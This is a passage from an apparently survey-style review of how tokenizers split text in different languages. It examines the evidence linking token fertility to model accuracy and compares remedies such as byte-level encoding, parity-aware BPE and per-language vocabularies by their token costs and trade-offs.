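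Splitting words into more tokens could plausibly lead to worse answers, because a model has to assemble the meaning of a split word from several positions, while a word with its own token has one learned representation. The effect is hard to isolate because languages with high fertility usually also have little training text, which itself lowers accuracy. Two studies of African languages appear to reach opposite conclusions about the link between fertility and accuracy.

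### Fifty regressions on African languages

Lundin and colleagues tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in five subjects, translated into 16 African languages. There seem to be 100 questions per subject in each language, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The models had to answer with one letter, and guessing gives 25%. On average, the models' accuracy was 30 points lower in the African languages than in English.

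For ten of the models, the team fitted a straight line in each subject, with one point per language:

accuracy = intercept + slope × fertility

All 50 slopes were negative, and 24 were significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 50 tests, so the team applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Twelve slopes remained significant, with accuracy falling by 8 to 18.5 points for each extra token per word. Five of the twelve are in microeconomics and none are in global facts.

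All fifty slopes are negative, but the results are far from independent, which makes them weaker evidence. All the lines use the same languages, and a language with little text on the web tends to have high fertility with every tokenizer.

The significant slopes also come mostly from the weaker models:

| Model | Average accuracy in African languages | Slopes significant after correction (of 5) |
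|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.1% | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.6% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.0% | 3 |
| Phi-4 | 37.0% | 3 |
| Pixtral 12B | 33.0% | 3 |
| Aya 23 35B | 23.5% | 1 |

In seven of the twelve cases, the model's average for that subject across the African languages was between 26% and 31%, close to guessing. Qwen2.5 averaged 27.1% in geography, yet its line falls by 15.5 points per token. A line that steep is hard to get from languages in which a model mostly guesses, unless a few of them score far above the rest.

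Lundin and colleagues say their regressions cover 16 languages, but the reported statistics imply 17. In a regression with one predictor, R² = t²/(t² + n − 2), where t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of points. For GPT-4o in mathematics, t is −1.571 and R² is 0.141, which gives n = 17. The other regressions give the same number. The paper does not name the seventeenth language, but English and French are the obvious candidates because the team tested both as baselines.

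### No correlation for GPT-4o

Somide compared fertility ratios for GPT-4o's tokenizer with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. The accuracy figures come from AfroBench, a published collection of benchmarks, and are averages over three tasks: AfriMMLU, school mathematics problems, and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.039 (p = 0.89), or 0.207 without Amharic (p = 0.48). Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

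The choice of tasks does not explain the disagreement. On AfriMMLU alone, Somide's figures give a correlation of −0.06, or 0.15 without Amharic. Lundin and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o on the same benchmark and found correlations from −0.29 to −0.50.

Chance explains part of the difference between the two papers' results. With 15 languages, a correlation must be above about 0.51 or below about −0.51 to be significant. The 95% interval around Somide's correlation of 0.039 runs from −0.48 to 0.54, which includes four of Lundin and colleagues' five values for GPT-4o. Somide argues that low statistical power is not the only reason for the null result, but an interval this wide cannot rule out a moderate relationship. For GPT-4o, the two papers agree more than their summaries suggest, because none of Lundin and colleagues' five slopes survived the correction either.

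Including English would explain more. English has the lowest fertility and the highest accuracy, so it raises the low-fertility end of the line. Adding GPT-4o's English score of 88.6% to Somide's 14 languages in Latin script changes the AfriMMLU correlation from 0.15 to −0.17. A comparison that includes English partly measures the difference between English and all the other languages, which could have many causes besides the tokenizer.

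The two papers also seem to have very different fertilities for Amharic. Somide measured 8.97 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Lundin and colleagues call Amharic's fertility "intermediate" in a passage that gives 2.8 for Swahili and 2.6 for Zulu. Their line for GPT-4o in geography starts at 95.2% and falls by 15.1 points for each additional token per word, so at 8.97 it would give an accuracy of −40%. A fitted line can't miss an isolated point by that much, because a point so far from the others largely determines the slope. Their Amharic value must therefore have been much lower. Somide's value is more credible because it fits the premium of 6.76 that Câmara measured on the Declaration.

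With Amharic at 8.97 tokens per word, the relationship between tokens per word and accuracy almost disappears. GPT-4o scores 56.8% on AfriMMLU in Amharic, close to its average for African languages. In a line fitted to Somide's 15 languages and English, accuracy falls by only about 1 point for each extra token per word.

### Equal fertility, unequal accuracy

Some of the languages in Somide's comparison have almost the same fertility but very different accuracy:

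| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-4o accuracy, average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 1.81 | 45.2% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 74.4% |
| Akan/Twi | 1.91 | 41.6% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 59.3% |

GPT-4o is twice as accurate in Swahili as in Wolof, although its tokenizer uses about the same number of tokens per word in both. It also does much better in Amharic than in Wolof, even though Amharic takes nearly five times as many tokens per word.

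Somide attributes this to the amount of training text in each language. Swahili has a large presence on the web, Wolof and Twi have very little, and Amharic has a fair amount of news and religious writing. This explanation fits the scores, but Somide did not measure how much text in each language was in GPT-4o's training data, and OpenAI has not published those amounts.

A shortage of training text may both raise a language's fertility and lower the model's accuracy. If so, training text is a confounder (a common cause of both), and fertility and accuracy would be correlated even if splitting words did no harm. Lundin and colleagues state that they cannot separate the effect of splitting words from the effect of scarce training text.

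Like fertility, a language's premium doesn't reliably predict its score. Yoruba's premium on the Declaration is nearly twice Zulu's, yet GPT-4o scores 63.6% in Yoruba, about the same as in Zulu.

Models that share a tokenizer give another way to look at the question. Lundin and colleagues left OpenAI's o1 out of their regressions because they considered its tokenizer unknown, but Somide lists OpenAI's o-series with the tokenizer of GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 likewise shares V3's. In both pairs, the reasoning model has a much smaller gap to English:

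| Model | African average | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 26.4 points |
| o1 | 75.6% | 15.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54.0% | 34.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 22.9 points |

The questions have the same number of tokens for both models in each pair, so the gap can shrink by more than 11 points without any change to the tokenizer. Part of that reduction may be a ceiling effect, because GPT-4o and V3 already scored over 88% in English and had little room to improve there. The remaining gap could come partly from the tokenizer.

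### Can statistics remove the effect of training data?

Chiu used published scores to try to separate the tokenizer's effect from that of training data. For English, Chiu compared 22 models on six benchmarks and found no significant link between any tokenizer measure and accuracy. The strongest correlation was −0.38 (p = 0.08), between average fertility and a test of general knowledge, and it weakened to −0.26 when Chiu adjusted for model size. However, English is a poor test for an effect because its fertility varied only between 1.42 and 1.67 across all of Chiu's tokenizers.

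The multilingual comparison covers seven models in eleven languages on MMLU-ProX, a translated set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Chiu used a regression that allows each model its own baseline and adjusts for its size. The measures are standardised, so each effect is the change in score for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the measure:

| Measure | Effect on score | p |
|---|---|---|
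| Share of words kept whole | +5.7 points | < 0.001 |
| Characters per token | +5.0 points | < 0.001 |
| Tokens per character, relative to English | −4.3 points | < 0.001 |
| Fertility | −1.3 points | 0.065 |

Fertility is the weakest of the four measures, probably in part because Chiu counts words by spaces, which distorts fertility in Japanese and Thai. *TokLens* calls the measure in the third row parity, but it comes from Wikipedia articles that are not translations of each other, so it is not a premium.

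Chiu then added the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a control, to stand in for the amount of training data. The effect of words kept whole fell from 5.7 to 4.3 points and remained significant, while fertility's effect became even weaker (p = 0.14). But fertility's effect became significant when Chiu instead used the share of the vocabulary in the language's script as the stand-in. Because the result depends on the choice of control, it is weak evidence for or against an effect of fertility.

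The p-values are also too small. The regression accounts for the similarity between scores from the same model, but not between scores for the same language. All seven scores for Hindi are affected by whatever makes Hindi hard for models, including a shortage of text. The 77 scores therefore provide little more information about differences between languages than 11 independent scores would.

Chiu also examined five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that have the same tokenizer and training data. A tenfold increase in size raised the English score by 34.9 points and the Hindi score by 25.8. Languages in which the tokenizer keeps more words whole generally gained more (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.78 after adjusting for Wikipedia articles). Although Chiu calls this a controlled experiment, it doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because all five models use the same tokenizer.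 The comparison is again between languages that differ in their training text as well as in how the tokenizer splits them. Chiu acknowledges in the limitations section that the evidence is correlational.

### Training models with different tokenizers

A direct test is to train models on the same text with different tokenizers. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* reports such a test of 24 new tokenizers, 12 for English and 12 for five European languages. The team trained one 2.6-billion-parameter model with each, plus two models with GPT-2's tokenizer for comparison.

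If lower fertility always helped, larger vocabularies should have raised accuracy, because fertility fell every time the vocabulary grew. The average accuracies of the five-language models, in percent, show a less regular pattern:

| Language | Vocabulary of 33,000 | Vocabulary of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| French | 36.7 | 38.1 |
| Italian | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| Spanish | 41.8 | 42.6 |
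| English | 47.4 | 47.7 |

French, Italian and Spanish improved by about a point, German got worse, and English barely changed. Each language other than English had only four to six tasks, and the team trained each model once, so differences of this size could be noise.

The team found that the correlations of fertility and premiums with accuracy varied in direction and strength from task to task. They suggest that fertility predicts accuracy only while the vocabulary is too small for its languages, and that reducing fertility further after that point brings no benefit. They say low fertility may be necessary for good performance but is not sufficient.

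The five-language model with GPT-2's English-centred vocabulary came closest to testing a badly matched tokenizer. It averaged 39.4%, compared with 40.2% to 41.4% for the models with purpose-built tokenizers. The average loss was therefore at most 2 percentage points, although the paper describes the loss from English-centred tokenizers as severe. Results on single tasks varied much more. Accuracy at sorting German news articles by topic ranged from 15% to 43% depending on the tokenizer, where guessing would be expected to score 11%.

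Even this loss might come from having less training text in those languages, rather than from the way the tokenizer splits words. Each model's training used a fixed number of tokens, so the one with GPT-2's tokenizer was probably trained on less German, French, Italian and Spanish text than the others.

### Translation shows the clearest effect

Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, avoided that problem by training every model on the same text, regardless of how many tokens it became. They trained two models with each of six existing tokenizers, one with about 350 million parameters and one with about 2.7 billion, almost entirely on English web pages. They tested the models on English multiple-choice questions and, after further training on examples, on summarizing English news and translating between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese.

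In English, the choice of tokenizer made little consistent difference to scores. Average scores on the reasoning questions ranged from 54.7 to 56.3 for the larger models, and the ranking of the small models did not predict how the larger ones ranked. Tokenizers that used fewer tokens tended to score higher on multiple-choice questions (a correlation of −0.59 between token count and score), but not on summarization (−0.09).

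The results for translation were much clearer. The scores below measure errors, so lower is better:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 256,000 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32,000 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Falcon | 65,000 | 10.7 | 8.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 |

The ranking was nearly the same at both sizes. The small model with Aya 23's multilingual tokenizer made fewer errors than the larger one with GPT-2's. Across tokenizers and languages, higher token counts correlated with more translation errors (0.77).

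The gap between tokenizers was widest when the model had to write in a language other than English. Among the larger models, the error score for translating out of English was 8.0 with Aya 23's tokenizer and 11.9 with GPT-2's, a difference of 3.9. For translating into English, the scores were 5.5 and 7.2, a difference of 1.7. Splitting words may matter more for output than for input, because a model that writes a word in several pieces has to get each piece right.

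A larger vocabulary adds parameters, which may explain some of the advantage of the small model with Aya 23's tokenizer. It had 566 million parameters, compared with 356 million for the model with GPT-2's, and took more than twice as long to train. The second-best tokenizer, Phi-3-mini's, has the smallest vocabulary of the six, so a tokenizer can do well without a large vocabulary.

Lotz and colleagues also checked how well token counts predict which of two tokenizers gives better translations. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every prediction is right, token count alone scored 0.53. A measure of how closely token frequencies follow the pattern typical of words in natural language scored 0.70, and a combination of three measures, none of them token count, scored 0.76. So a tokenizer's effect on translation seems to depend on which tokens it produces as well as how many.

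Other researchers disagree about whether token counts predict performance in English. Lotz and colleagues report that Goldman and colleagues (2024) found that token counts predict performance well when the tests include writing tasks. They also say that Schmidt and colleagues (2024), who used only English multiple-choice tests, are among those who doubt that compression is enough to judge a tokenizer.

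### Latin and the effect of the task

Work on Latin shows how much such results depend on the model and the task. For *LAMB*, a model that analyses Latin text, McCarthy compared eight tokenizers in 384 training runs. The runs combined each tokenizer with three model designs, four sets of training settings and four random starting points. All models started from random weights, so earlier training could not favour any tokenizer.

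The tokenizer had a sizable effect on how well models found names in a text and labelled parts of speech. A tokenizer that uses grammatical structure to help split Latin words was the best for one model design but failed badly with the other two. McCarthy could not explain why. A ranking of tokenizers from one model design may therefore not hold for another.

High fertility did not always go with poor results, either. In a separate comparison of existing models, BERT-base-cased, an early English model, split Latin names into more pieces than any other general-purpose model, with over three tokens per name word. It still found names better than the newer ModernBERT-base, scoring 66.7 out of 100 overall, compared with 61.3.

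McCarthy suggests that splitting could even help with names, because a model that has never seen a name may have seen its parts. Part-of-speech labelling is different because every word gets a label and the surrounding sentence provides many clues. On that task, models trained specifically for Latin took the top five places, but they had Latin tokenizers and were trained on far more Latin text, so their lead does not show which of the two mattered.

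### What the evidence supports about cause

The translation experiments are the best evidence that a tokenizer can cause worse results. They changed the tokenizer while keeping the text the same, and found similar rankings at two model sizes. The models were trained almost entirely on English before they were trained to translate, so the effect may be smaller in a model trained on a lot of text in the language. For English tasks, there is little sign that the choice among reasonable tokenizers matters. For multiple-choice questions in other European languages, the average effects are small and do not consistently favour lower fertility.

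None of these experiments included a language with a premium as high as that of Amharic, Odia or Santali with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The African regressions cannot show how much the tokenizer alone affects accuracy in such languages, because attributing their slopes entirely to the tokenizer predicts impossible scores. Gemma 4's tokenizer uses 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, 5.93 fewer than GPT-4o's. At the smallest of the slopes that survived correction, about 8 points per token, that reduction would add 47 points to GPT-4o's 56.8% in Amharic, for a score above 100%.

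A high premium also reduces how much content a model is trained on under a fixed token budget. Some of the harm that appears to come from a shortage of text could therefore come from the tokenizer, and a regression that adjusts for the amount of training text would hide that effect.

Neither African study replaces testing the models under consideration in the language concerned. Somide concludes from the missing correlation that developers can switch to a tokenizer with lower fertility without a predictable loss of accuracy. But Somide compared languages within GPT-4o, and switching to Gemma 4's tokenizer means switching to Gemma 4, which was trained differently. Only a test of both models in Amharic can show whether Gemma 4 answers Amharic questions as well as GPT-4o.

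## What reduces the gap, and at what price?

The simplest remedies change what users pay or type, without changing the model. Replacing or removing the tokenizer is more thorough than any of these, but it usually means training a new model.

### Charging by character or byte

If a provider billed by the character or byte, the price would not depend on how the tokenizer splits a text. But languages also differ in how many characters and bytes they need for the same content. With per-character billing, Japanese would cost 0.44 times as much as English, and with per-byte billing about 1.3 times as much. Shan would cost 3.94 times as much as English with per-byte billing, far less than its premium of 15.05 with GPT-4's original tokenizer.

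Hindi speakers would probably pay more than they do now if providers charged by the byte. Gemma 3's tokenizer averages 9.3 bytes per Hindi token and uses 1.34 times as many tokens for Hindi text as for the English version. Since English tokens average between 4.3 and 5.2 bytes, the Hindi text must have roughly 2.4 to 2.9 times as many bytes as the English. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it has only 1.57 times as many tokens.

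A provider could instead divide its token price by each language's premium, which would make bills for the same content equal on average. A Santali request would still take almost 14 times as many tokens, so the provider or its other customers would have to cover the extra cost. The price change also wouldn't speed up responses or fit more text into the context window.

### Translating prompts into English

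Users can also translate a question into English, send it to the model and translate the answer back. This saves nothing if the same model does the translating. For a question and an answer of 200 English tokens each, or 1,002 tokens each in Odia, asking directly in Odia costs 1.25 cents at the GPT-5 prices in Somide's survey. Translating the question, answering in English and translating the answer back costs 1.75 cents, because the model processes the English as well as all the Odia.

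The English request alone costs a quarter of a cent, so a separate translation program saves money if it charges less than a cent for both translations. Translation is more useful for long documents. If an Odia contract is too long for the context window, a program can translate it in pieces. The English version has a fifth as many tokens, so it may fit. The user pays for the translation once and can then ask any number of questions about it.

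Translation might also improve the answers. GPT-4o scores about 26 points lower on AfriMMLU in the African languages than in English. A perfect translator could close that gap, but real translators would close less of it, and they tend to be worst in the languages with little text, which often have the highest premiums. A user who doesn't read English may also miss errors in names, legal terms or tone.

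### Adding tokens to a finished model

A developer who has a model's weights can extend its vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, which is a row of numbers in the model's input table. An output table, which some models share with the input, has another row for scoring the token as a possible next one. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Find frequent strings in the target language that have no token.
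2. Add a row for each of them to the tables.
3. Give the rows starting values. A common choice is the average of the embeddings for the pieces into which the old tokenizer split the string. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "moto" would start as the average of m, ot and o.
4. Continue training on text in the target language, usually mixed with English so that the model does not get worse at English.

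Ten thousand new tokens add 41 million weights to each table in a model with a width of 4,096. The further training is likely to be a larger burden, because the model learned these words as sequences of pieces and now has to learn them as units. The survey *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) lists work from 2023 in which such an expansion lowered token counts for Southeast Asian languages.

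The pre-tokenization rule can limit the gain from adding merges, as the title of the Nepali study *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* indicates. Added merges cannot rejoin a word that the rule has split, such as "nepālī". The developer then has to change the rule too, which can change how the tokenizer splits text in languages the model already handles well.

A more radical option is to convert a finished model so that it reads bytes. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) examines Bwen-8B, a conversion of Qwen3 8B. A small added module groups bytes into patches, and the original transformer processes the patches as it used to process tokens. The module was trained to reproduce the old tokenizer's cuts. In each of 18 languages that Qwen's tokenizer splits heavily, the converted model keeps at least 97% of them. Across 17 South and Southeast Asian languages, it produces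 6.19 times as many patches per Unicode character as in English, compared with 6.10 times as many tokens before the conversion.

Removing the tokenizer did not help these languages. Kim calculates that deleting the cuts that fall inside a written letter, for example between a consonant and its vowel sign, would lower the ratio to 2.25, but no one has tested this by retraining the full model without those cuts.

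### A balanced and larger vocabulary

Developers who train a new model can choose which text the tokenizer learns from. They usually sample it with a temperature, τ, that reduces the dominance of large languages:

share of a language = (its amount of text)^(1/τ) / (the sum of the same quantity over all languages)

If one language has 1,000 times as much text as another, the ratio in the sample depends on τ as follows:

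| Temperature | Ratio in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1 (natural proportions) | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1.21 | 301 to 1 |
| 3.3 | 8 to 1 |
| Unlimited (equal shares) | 1 to 1 |

Foroutan and colleagues compared sampling at a temperature of 3.3 with sampling equal numbers of documents for 30 languages, using ordinary BPE and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Equal numbers lowered the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.067 to 0.051 and the total count on FLORES+ by about 2%. They still argue against balancing, because it fits the tokenizer to a different mixture of languages from the one the model will process in use, and may increase token counts in the most common languages. The lower total on FLORES+ doesn't show that balancing would reduce the total in use, since that corpus contains the same amount of content in every language.

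Sampling also has limits. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried two sampling settings on nine languages with vocabularies of up to 250,000 tokens. Hindi, Bengali and Telugu still took far more tokens than the languages in Latin script. Choosing the vocabulary more deliberately can help. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* cites a 2021 result by Zheng and colleagues, who reduced fertility by 15 to 30% in poorly served languages by reallocating tokens.

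Evidence that larger vocabularies reduce the gap is mixed. When Foroutan and colleagues doubled their vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.067 to 0.056 and the total token count fell by 11%. But in a tokenizer trained on 101 languages for *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, increasing the vocabulary from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens reduced English token counts by 24.2% and Hindi counts by only 5.6%, so Hindi's premium rose from 2.57 to 3.20. Premiums rose for 75 of the 203 languages other than English, while Arabic and Korean moved closer to parity.

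The extra tokens also make the model larger:

extra weights = extra tokens × width × number of tables

Adding 100,000 tokens to the vocabulary of a model with a width of 4,096 adds about 410 million weights, or 820 million if the input and output tables are separate. That is 5 or 10% of a model with 8 billion weights. In a model with 1 billion weights and a width of 2,048, the same number of tokens would take up a fifth of the weights with a single table. The input table uses memory but adds almost no computation, since the model only looks up one row per token. But the model uses the output table to score every token in the vocabulary at each step, so at a width of 4,096 the extra tokens add about 0.8 billion operations per generated token.

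### Merging for the language that is worst off

Parity-aware BPE, the method that Foroutan and colleagues propose, changes how training chooses each merge. It uses two sets of text, a large collection sorted by language for counting pairs and a small parallel corpus for comparing languages. Each round has four steps:

1. Count the tokens in every language's version of the parallel corpus.
2. Find the language with the most tokens.
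3. In that language's part of the large collection, find the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens.
4. Merge that pair everywhere, in all languages.

Suppose the large collection has the sixteen English words from the first section, in which "u + n" occurs nine times and "o + t" seven. Its Swahili part has "jua" (sun) twice and "juu" (up) once. The parallel corpus has two words, "sun" and "up", with their translations.

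| | English | Swahili | Next merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | s · u · n, u · p (5) | j · u · a, j · u · u (6) | j + u, the top pair in Swahili |
| After one merge | s · u · n, u · p (5) | ju · a, ju · u (4) | u + n, the top pair in English |
| After two merges | s · un, u · p (4) | ju · a, ju · u (4) | |

Ordinary BPE would have used both merges on English, "u + n" and then "o + t". Swahili would still take six tokens, while English would take four.

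The method lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 on 30 languages, with a vocabulary of 128,000 and training text from the web collection FineWeb2. The average difference between two languages fell from about 13% of the mean token count to 1.4%. Both tokenizers averaged about 36 tokens per sentence, so the more even distribution did not increase the total number of tokens. A parallel corpus of only 100 sentences was enough to lower the coefficient to 0.014. After training, the tokenizer applies its merges exactly as an ordinary one does.

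These results depend on the data and the number of languages. The parallel text used to choose merges and the test text both came from FLORES+, so they matched unusually closely. With training text from another web collection, mC4, the coefficient fell only to 0.027. With 60 languages, it fell from 0.144 to 0.083, and the total token count rose by 5%.

A language can also be chosen for merge after merge without improving, for example because its tokens already fill whole chunks. One variant therefore limits how often a language can be chosen. With 30 languages, the limit is about one merge in fifteen. Another variant makes the first half of the merges by the ordinary rule. On 60 languages, combining the two gave the same total count as ordinary BPE but lowered the coefficient only to 0.116.

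*Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) reports the opposite result with a vocabulary of 200,000. Parity-aware BPE had a higher Gini coefficient than ordinary BPE (0.156 against 0.134) and encoded 22% less text per token. The comparison seems to cover about 90 languages, so the method may lose its advantage as more languages share a fixed number of merges.

To check whether accuracy suffered, Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them in 22 languages. The model with the half-ordinary variant scored higher than the one with ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower in six. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 44.2% in English and fell from 42.8% to 39.2% in Persian, both within the margin of error. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because many scores were within a few points of chance. It also did not include the tokenizer with a coefficient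 of 0.007, because the models used tokenizers trained on mC4.

### A tokenizer for each language

*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) trains a separate tokenizer of 8,000 tokens for each of 21 languages, so the languages don't compete for merges. It then combines the vocabularies and keeps one entry for identical tokens, which reduces the total from 168,000 entries to fewer than 120,000. The tokenizer for the input's language splits the text into tokens for the model.

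Each language can then have its own pre-tokenization rule. Common rules split English contractions such as "I'd" at the apostrophe, but they also cut the Turkish "Türkiye'de" (in Turkey) into "Türkiye", "'d" and "e". Llama 3's tokenizer also splits the French "l'école" (the school) at the apostrophe, while MoTo's French tokenizer can keep it as one token.

Models with 1 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, improved in 18 of the 21 languages and maintained their performance in English. However, Altıntaş and Raffel report that English text takes 22% more tokens than with Llama 3's tokenizer, and 31% more with parity-aware BPE. The method also requires identifying the language of each text, which is awkward for mixed-language text such as Hinglish.

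### Recoding bytes

A model that reads raw bytes needs no learned vocabulary, but its token costs still differ between languages. Arnett and colleagues point out that its token premiums are the byte premiums. Sequences also get much longer in all languages. An English sentence in FLORES-200 averages 131 bytes.

Byte-level models have an advantage in prediction. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) ranks models by how well they predict text in 200 languages. A pure byte-level model had the best average rank, while a model with an ordinary tokenizer did poorly.

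*MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) keeps the bytes but changes what they stand for. The program Morfessor first splits words into likely morphemes and selects 4,096 of them for each of 99 languages, regardless of how much text the language has. To free byte values for encoding these morphemes, MYTE writes each capital letter from A to Z as a marker followed by the lower-case letter. This leaves 25 of the 26 values that UTF-8 uses for capitals free to begin morpheme codes.

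Within each of eight groups of scripts, the 64 most useful morphemes get codes of two bytes, the next 4,096 get three, and the rest get four. A Burmese morpheme of five characters takes 15 bytes in UTF-8 but at most four in MYTE. These are the averages on FLORES-200:

| Languages | UTF-8 bytes per sentence | MYTE bytes per sentence | UTF-8 premium | MYTE premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 109 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
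| Latin script, little data | 147 | 128 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Other scripts, little data | 305 | 145 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Santali | 365 | 365 | 2.80 | 3.35 |

With MYTE, the highest premium among the 99 languages fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Santali was not one of them, and none of them uses its script, so MYTE had no codes for it. Santali's premium rose because the encoded English text became shorter. The code space still has room for Santali morphemes, so a later version could include them.

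Limisiewicz and colleagues trained a model on these codes and compared it with ByT5, which has the same design but uses UTF-8. Their large model took 26.7 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 31.8 for ByT5. It scored higher on question answering (75.3 against 73.2) but lower on semantic parsing, where the model turns a request into a formal command (19.6 against 25.1).

### Models that learn where to cut

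Other byte-level models shorten their sequences internally. In MAGNET, a small transformer reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor estimates the probability that a segment ends at each byte. The model averages the bytes' representations within each segment, and its largest part processes only these averages. A final small transformer turns the result back into bytes. The boundary predictor is trained jointly with the rest of the model, with a penalty that keeps the average segment near a chosen length.

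Earlier models of this kind used the same segment length for every language. In an example from Ahia and colleagues, an English sentence has 43 bytes and its Telugu translation has 148. At five bytes per segment, the English takes about 9 segments and the Telugu about 30. MAGNET has a separate predictor for each group of scripts, with a segment length based on the average number of bytes per word. The length is 5 bytes for Latin script, 10 for Cyrillic and 20 for the Indian scripts, so the Telugu sentence would take about 7 segments.

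On FLORES-200, this reduced the number of segments for the Indian languages nearly fivefold compared with a single predictor. But as the segments grew longer, average performance in the Indian languages fell by about 5%, while it fell little in languages written in Latin and Cyrillic scripts. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in Telugu was 66.5% with segments of about 4 bytes and 64.7% with segments of 20 bytes.

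Setting the length by words also brings back the weakness of fertility, since a Telugu word may hold more meaning than an English one. Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar (2025), in *FLEXITOKENS*, set it from parallel text instead:

bytes per segment in a language = bytes per segment in English × byte premium

One method uses the same predictor for all languages and penalises it only when the segment length leaves a set range, so technical or unfamiliar text can get longer or shorter segments. On FLORES-200, all the languages needed similar numbers of segments. With a BPE tokenizer trained on the same six languages, Hindi and Telugu needed twice as many tokens as the others, and Urdu, which was not in the training text, needed six times as many. The largest model had only 388 million parameters and scored close to chance on MMLU, so it is unclear whether these gains hold in models large enough to be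 useful.

Learned boundaries do not produce parity unless the model is trained for it. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a new patch where the next byte is hard for a small model to predict. If that small model was trained on more English than Khmer, it will probably predict English better, and English will then get longer patches. *H-Net++* (2025), a Persian model that learns its own chunks, predicts text 12% better than a Persian GPT-2, but because it covers only one language, the result is not evidence about parity.

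### Four methods on the same text

In *Equity with Efficiency*, Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 203 gigabytes of text in English and ten languages used in Southeast Asia. The BPE and parity-aware BPE tokenizers had vocabularies of 90,000 tokens, and MYTE had 90,000 morphemes.

| | BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
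| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| Training tokens or patches (billions) | 72 | 82 | 269 | 42 |
| Training time (hours) | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| English sentence completion (%) | 54.4 | 53.2 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Inference between sentences, several languages (%) | 40.6 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Cause and effect, several languages (%) | 61.0 | 58.7 | 54.9 | 53.3 |
| Translation from English (BLEU, 0–100) | 13.4 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.8 |

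Parity-aware BPE came closest to equal token counts, but it used 14% more tokens and 28% more training time than ordinary BPE. Its average premium of 1.24 looks high for such a low Gini coefficient, probably because the ten other languages take similar numbers of tokens while English still takes fewer.

MYTE was best at translation and at inference between sentences, but took more than four times as long to train as BPE. Lee and colleagues also trained models on an equal number of tokens and report the same conclusions. BLT's high premium fits the expectation that its patches favour well-represented languages. Its low accuracy may reflect the limited training data, as Lee and colleagues suggest, more than a flaw in the design.

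### Is an equal number of tokens the right goal?

The case for parity is strongest for price, because two people who ask the same question should not be charged different amounts for using different languages. But a vocabulary holds a limited number of tokens, so some of the savings for one language raise token counts in others.

Whether reducing the gap raises or lowers a provider's total token count depends on the mix of languages it processes. Suppose that 99% of the content is English and 1% is Odia, with a premium of 5. A new tokenizer brings both languages to 1.31 times the old English count, which is the English increase that Altıntaş and Raffel report for parity-aware BPE. Odia speakers then use 74% fewer tokens, but the provider's total rises by 26%. If Odia makes up 10% of the content, the total falls by 6%, although the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases.

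Exact parity also doesn't account for differences between the languages themselves. The lowest achievable premium is below 1 for Nepali but above 1 for French, so making the two equal would mean giving up possible token savings in Nepali or using more tokens for English. The separate vocabulary sizes that Arnett and colleagues fitted had a similar drawback, because they made English tokenization less efficient than it could have been.

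Equal token counts do not guarantee equal performance across languages, either. Meister cautions that fairness measures such as the Gini coefficient reflect only token counts, not differences in what models can do in each language. In the Southeast Asian comparison, parity-aware BPE had a far lower Gini coefficient than ordinary BPE but did worse at translation and at questions about cause and effect. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* also warns that compressing a language too far can lose its linguistic structure, and the drop in the Indian languages with MAGNET's longest segments may be an example.

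Limiting the highest premium would be a more modest goal than parity. A developer could, for example, require that no language exceed a premium of 2, and then minimise total tokens for the expected mix of users. GPT-4o's tokenizer already meets that limit for most Indian languages, so new merges would go to languages still above it, such as Odia and Santali, and Hindi would not need to match English exactly. Sarvam-30B's tokenizer comes close to this goal.
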